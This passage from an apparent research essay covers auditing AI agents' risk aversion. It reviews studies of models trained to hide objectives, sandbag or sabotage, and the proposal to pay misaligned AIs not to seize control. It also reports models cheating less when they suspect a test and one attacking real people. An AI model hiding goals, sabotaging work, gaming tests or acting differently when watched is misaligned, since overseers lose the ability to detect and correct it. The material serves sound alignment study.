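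The paper argues that false connections usually cause more trouble in practice than missed ones. But missed connections are worse for a developer who wants to remove an agent's caution completely. If a search finds no second route to caution, the most likely error is that it missed one.

### Searching for planted behaviour in larger models

Nobody can compile a modern language model from a program, so researchers train a behaviour into an existing model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The flaws were invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it.

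People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same model to AI auditors. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internals and searching its training data.

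Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a broader benchmark of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools.

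| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only sample text from the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that the most effective way to uncover a model's secret was to write the start of its answer and let it continue. These results seem to conflict with the earlier game, in which tools that look inside the network were among the most useful. But finding a hidden behaviour is a different task from identifying the mechanism behind a known one. A tester already knows that the agent declines gambles, and more samples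 of its text may not show whether a loss weight or a pessimistic belief is responsible.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each case had ten attributes, and each rule depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned a false explanation, and some learned none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions.

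When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, measuring how strongly each attribute affected the decision score raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Three other internal methods gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly picked up which attributes and values were in the question. A tester who finds the stated loss in an agent's activations and takes it for the weighted loss makes the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the rules as explicit decision trees, so the mechanism in this benchmark is not fully known, even though the rule is.

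### Few audits measure false alarms

The success rates in *AuditBench* measure how often an auditor finds a planted behaviour. Every model in it has one, so the rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a behaviour in a model with nothing planted. The auditor is also allowed ten guesses, which makes success easier.

Two smaller exercises did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models that underperformed on purpose wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase. Taylor and colleagues had deliberately allowed the models to have odd but harmless habits, and they caution that ten models are too few to estimate detection rates.

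The other exercise went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without concealing it. A human auditor working with an AI auditor identified all three and cleared both harmless models. But even a method with a 50% false-alarm rate would clear two harmless models a quarter of the time. The AI auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were easy to miss among some 2,100 conversations per model, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. An average over hundreds of gambles could similarly hide a rule that makes an agent refuse only a few of them.

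### Whether the error rates carry over

Planted behaviour can be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. The average change in activations on the first few words of unrelated text often revealed the training topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the change translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

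A tester who plants a loss weight by training an agent on thousands of gambles could therefore find a strong "risk" direction that reflects only the topic of the training data. As a control, the tester can train a sham agent on the same gambles, with answers that show no caution. If the sham agent also passes the test, the test is detecting training on gambles rather than a loss weight.

How a behaviour is planted also affects how often tools find it. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It was 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Techniques that work on one model may also fail on a replica of it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game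 Model Organism*, recreated the model from Anthropic's auditing game on a different base model. Two sampling techniques that had revealed information about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original almost never worked on the replica.

Differences in how strongly the models show the planted behavior do not explain all of this. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of four tools that examine a model's internals still varied widely, and no training method was consistently the easiest to detect. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, and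 usually much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. An ordinary agent's caution probably also comes from its original training, so tests may miss it more often than they miss planted caution.

Gupta and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both argue that a method's failures, at least, should carry over from simple planted mechanisms to real ones, because the real ones are harder. This is plausible but uncertain, since planting can make a mechanism artificially hard to find. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfect scores, and suggested that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

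Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a related problem in the *Pando* models, whose released versions kept only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's knowledge and chat quality improved, the more the results improved for one of the tools that Zhong and colleagues had found unhelpful. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the tool's failures came from damage to the models.

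For a frontier agent, the tester should use several training methods to build the rival mechanisms into copies of that agent's base model, then check that each copy still reasons and converses normally. An outside tester may have to use a smaller open model instead. In either case, the agent's caution may have arisen in a way that none of the copies reproduce, so the tester should report the range of error rates across training methods rather than one average.

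The lower end of the range matters most when an agent fails the test. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a failure lowers the tester's confidence in a loss weight from 30% to 9%. If the hit rate is 35% instead, a pass still raises that confidence from 30% to 60%, but a failure lowers it only to 24%, which is far too high to rule out a loss weight.

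## Check that the mechanism persists at higher stakes and outside tests

Even a test with known error rates covers only the tested conditions. Suppose the cautious agent has passed every check so far, and a loss weight of 2 does explain why it declines the coin gamble. The stakes were still small, the agent may have recognised the offers as a test, and its developer will probably train it again. Any of these could make the result a poor guide to the agent's important decisions.

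### Paying an AI not to rebel

One safety proposal depends heavily on an AI's caution carrying over from small stakes to enormous ones. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should consider training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They are concerned about a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, which might try to seize control because its developers would otherwise modify it or shut it down. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose. But an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe as payment if it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe.

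An AI for which extra resources quickly lose their value would settle for far less. Forethought recommends this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, because the agent makes the same choice about a given gamble however rich it is. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01, the utility of $100 is 0.63, that of $500 is 0.993, and that of the whole universe is almost exactly 1.

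Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised amount x. It prefers to cooperate if:

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ $393

A promise of $394 therefore outweighs an even chance of unlimited resources. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, the promise is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

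Too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer stealing to cooperating. With α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Much less risk aversion can be enough to prevent rebellion. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001, but about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. It would accept that gamble 62% of the time, the same as an agent with no caution, so a tester who used only small stakes would miss its caution about large ones.

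### Small-stakes caution that disappears

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 finds the coin gamble as bad as a certain loss of $41. At a sensitivity of 0.05, it accepts the gamble 11% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 12% acceptance rate of an agent with a default bias.

Give that second agent the choice about rebellion, and let cooperating be its default. It counts every dollar equally, so for a prize of W dollars its score for rebelling is:

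0.05 × (0.5 × W − 0.51 × 394) − 2.5

The score turns positive when the prize passes about $502. For $1,000 the agent would almost always rebel, because the fixed bias of 2.5 logits is much smaller than the value the agent puts on the prize.

A loss weight also fails when the possible gain grows but the possible loss doesn't. It made the agent more cautious in the earlier stakes test because that test scaled the gain and the loss together. In a rebellion, the AI can lose only what it has, while the prize has no obvious limit. The table shows how often each agent accepts a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning the amount shown.

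| Mechanism | Win $120 | Win $400 | Win $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight of 2 | 12% | 99% | over 99% |
| Default bias of 2.5 logits | 12% | 99% | over 99% |
| Logarithmic utility, budget of $136 | 12% | 54% | over 99% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 11% | 17% | 18% |

Only the CARA agent stays cautious. Its utility has a ceiling, so it refuses any bet with an even chance of losing more than $69, however large the prize. Rabin treated this kind of refusal as absurd in people, but the proposal depends on it. If a tester correctly finds a loss weight of 2, that mechanism would not protect anyone here.

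An interchange intervention can check inside the network for the ceiling that constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) puts on the value of gains. The tester copies the network's internal value for a $1 million gain into its processing of the coin gamble. Acceptance should then rise only from 11% to 18% in a CARA agent, but to nearly 100% in an agent with a loss weight or a default bias.

How consistently the AI chooses also matters. The $394 example assumes that the AI always picks the option with the higher expected utility, however small the difference. This AI values both options about as much as a certain $69, so an agent as noisy as the one in the coin example would rebel half the time. An unlimited payment would lower that rate only to 47%, because extra money adds almost no utility. Raising the AI's confidence that it will receive the $394 from 51% to 90% would lower the rate to under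 1%. Forethought suggests ways to earn that confidence, such as a long record of paying AIs, and expects that AIs could become very confident of payment.

### Training methods and reasons for optimism

Forethought suggests established ways to instil this utility function. Developers could describe it in the document that sets out how an AI should behave, train the AI on invented texts about risk-averse AIs or on answers to hypothetical gambles, or steer the AI while it runs.

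Two newer methods would use real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between real gambles, such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10. Training rewards the choice that the target utility function favours, and the AI may spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning keeps the AI's ordinary training tasks but sets its pay so that maximising expected reward also maximises expected CARA utility. For rewards R between 0 and 1, one rule that does this is:

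payment = −100 × ln(1 − R)

A reward of 0.5 then earns $69 and a reward of 0.9 earns $230.

One reason for optimism is that the behaviour is easy to grade, because a developer can calculate the right choice for any stated gamble without knowing how much money the AI has or expects. Many degrees of risk aversion would also make deals affordable, and even an AI that cares only about paperclips would be manageable if it were cautious about resources. The function is also simple and may be quick to learn. In work by Betley's team, 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Forethought therefore hopes training could instil caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake it.

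The argument about what the AI would learn is less secure. Forethought reasons that a rational AI with accurate beliefs would be cautious about resources only if its underlying values made it so. Training could instead make the AI irrational or give it false beliefs, but either would hurt its performance on other tasks, so a change in values seems most likely. This reasoning is better at ruling out broad irrationality than a narrow habit. An AI that learned to decline whenever a prompt listed probabilities and prizes would do well in risk training and perform almost as well on other tasks.

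### Do trained models stay cautious at huge stakes?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose the option labelled "Cooperate". At the largest stakes, the original model chose this option about 2% of the time. Training on worked example answers raised the rate to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and steering raised it to 39%.

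A fixed default bias cannot explain 70% caution at such stakes, so something in the trained model carries over to them. But the model still failed to act cautiously in about three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even a 1% failure rate would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent opportunities.

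One gamble from the same benchmark shows which mechanisms it can distinguish. The AI has $70,000 and must choose between these options:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything

The CARA agent takes the first option, although the second is worth over $660,000 more on average. An agent with a loss weight would need a λ of about 120 to make the same choice. An agent that follows a crude rule of picking the likelier win would also choose the first option. Another set of questions penalises excessive caution and catches some such rules, but at very high stakes CARA itself comes close to "take the best chance of a few hundred dollars". A crude rule may be good enough for safety, as long as the agent still follows it when nobody lists the options.

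In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model had the description in its prompt and served as the teacher. A second copy answered 960 open-ended questions without the description, and training moved its answers towards what the teacher would have said. The training left out menus of two options with explicit probabilities, so the benchmark's format was new to the model.

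They then changed the benchmark's format. The model had to make the choice inside a longer piece of work, act through a software tool, interpret words such as "likely", or divide a budget freely. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, while versions trained directly on benchmark answers made it 46% to 57% of the time. Picking the best of twelve versions somewhat inflates the character-training results, and on two Gemma models direct training did as well or better.

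The failures are more informative about mechanisms. Without a menu, the directly trained models often answered in the template they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating on gambles close to the CARA agent's point of indifference and was too cautious every time, which looks more like a habit of refusing than the intended utility function. When trained on worked answers, the same model made the target choice 59% of the time at medium stakes but only 34% at the largest ones.

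As a side effect, character training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more often on a questionnaire. That could complicate deals, because Forethought proposes to pay for some work years later, once people can judge its quality. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would need about $633 in five years to match $394 now, and one that discounts it by 30% a year would need about $1,460.

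Thornley co-authored the proposal and both experiments. The experiments used only hypothetical choices and fairly small models. Forethought accepts that a huge gap remains between such gambles and a real chance to take over, and that every alignment method faces the same gap.

### Would the caution survive reflection?

A capable AI might decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is foolish. Forethought replies that a CARA agent has no inconsistency to correct. Such an agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall.

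Repeating the gamble doesn't make the CARA agent less cautious either. Suppose someone offers an agent 100 tosses of the coin gamble as a package. The average total gain is $1,000, and a large loss is unlikely. An agent with λ = 2 declines a single toss but values the package at about +$890, so it might reason that it should accept every toss. The CARA agent values the package at 100 times −$41, or about −$4,100, and still declines. The same holds for 100 copies of the agent that each face one toss.

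This defence depends on the AI having the utility function, so cautious behaviour alone does not provide it. An AI that has merely picked up a habit of declining could reflect on the habit and drop it. AIs can also only approximate CARA, so they may still be exploitable. Forethought answers that changing the AIs' preferences would not fix this, because the cause is limited computing power.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that training an AI not to try too hard probably wouldn't change how it plans at all. The essay, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the training would create "something like a surface patch" that fails as the AI becomes more capable, reflects and modifies itself. It says a planner that keeps pursuing a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pursues it a little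 and then stops. It adds that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its job.

The objection applies only partly to risk aversion. A CARA agent doesn't hold back its effort, and its utility function is hardly more complicated than a risk-neutral one. Forethought makes a similar point about simplicity but admits that nobody can yet predict which goals a network will find simpler. Its proposal is also meant for AIs that might fail to take over, and it concedes that an AI almost certain of success would rebel. For example, an AI sure of an $800 payment would rebel if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Neither side has tested its claim on AIs that can reflect on and modify themselves, so the best evidence so far is how today's trained caution behaves. The Gemma model's needless refusals make that caution look like a patch rather than a utility function.

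Another worry is that caution might make the AI refuse deals. A misaligned AI that avoids anything unusual may never rebel, but it may also never admit to its goals in return for payment. A CARA agent should want a credible payment with few conditions. Testers can check for this by offering a riskless $20 for departing from the default. At a sensitivity of 0.05, the CARA agent accepts 73% of the time, while the agent with a default bias accepts 18% of the time. At $394 both almost always accept, so an AI that still refuses is following some other rule.

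### Caution because of the test

An agent may also be cautious because it thinks someone is testing it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It can produce the same numbers as a loss weight. Suppose an agent counts gains and losses equally and accepts the coin gamble 62% of the time when it takes the offer as real, but only 10% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the tester sees:

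0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 62% = 12%

Outside the laboratory, most of that caution would vanish.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though this figure was not measured on gambles. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and neither has to change what the model does.

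Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators examined the model's internal state during automated audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

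A tester can measure how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour by varying whether the agent recognises it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a setting that tempts models to cheat, by adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls these results tentative. The added line may also have worked partly by reminding the model to behave well, but that reminder would be missing in normal use too.

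The tester would present the coin gamble to the cautious agent in three ways: with a line saying it is a test, without that line, and as part of realistic work such as a purchasing task. If a loss weight explains the caution, the agent should accept 12% of the time in all three. The tester could also use steering to suppress the agent's internal signal for "this is a test". If acceptance then rises from 12% towards 62%, and steering along random directions has no such effect, the agent's recognition of the test was causing its caution.

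Asking the agent whether it noticed the test is not enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI results in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent that thinks it is being tested can also become less careful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.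 Likewise, a tester should not dismiss a reckless gamble just because the agent called the money imaginary.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Either could produce good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise.

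### When to test again

Further training calls for the most complete retest, because it changes the network itself. For example, a developer who rewards an agent for average profit penalises it for declining the coin gamble. Training might lower the agent's loss weight, or it might only add a fixed push towards accepting, and the tester would again need larger stakes to tell which had happened.

The amount and type of training both matter. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared how easily adversarial prompts could get round a model's safeguards after training with different objectives. The objectives gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged sharply after 200,000 to 400,000, when two standard methods weakened the safeguards most. *Selective Generalization* also found a trade-off between learning new tasks and keeping earlier alignment training. A model may therefore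 pass a check early in a training run but fail it at the end. Caution can also develop late. In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, the Gemma models hardly changed for the first few million tokens and then became much more cautious.

New tools can change an agent's choices even when its weights stay the same. A tool that reverses a purchase makes the possible loss smaller, so a loss-weighting agent should accept purchases more often, and the tester should recalculate the prediction before calling this a failure of the model. By contrast, an agent given a calculator that returns expected values may start to follow the calculator's answer and stop weighing the loss itself.

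A new prompt can replace the agent's caution. The character that Dhoot and colleagues trained is supposed to adopt whatever value of α its operator specifies. If the caution comes only from a description in the prompt, deleting that description removes it. Smaller changes to the prompt matter too, and including the abstract of one study raised GPT-4o's loss weight.

Repeating every test after every change would take too much work, so a tester can instead run a short set of offers that distinguish the mechanisms, such as the coin gamble, the same gamble with a $1 million prize, and a riskless payment. The wording should be fresh each time. With 1,000 answers per offer, the standard error on a 12% acceptance rate is about one percentage point, so a shift to 16% would stand out. If there is a clear shift, the tester should run the full set of tests. After further training, the tester should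 repeat the internal tests even if the answers look the same, because the new network may produce them in a different way, and a probe or map fitted to the old network may no longer measure the right quantity.
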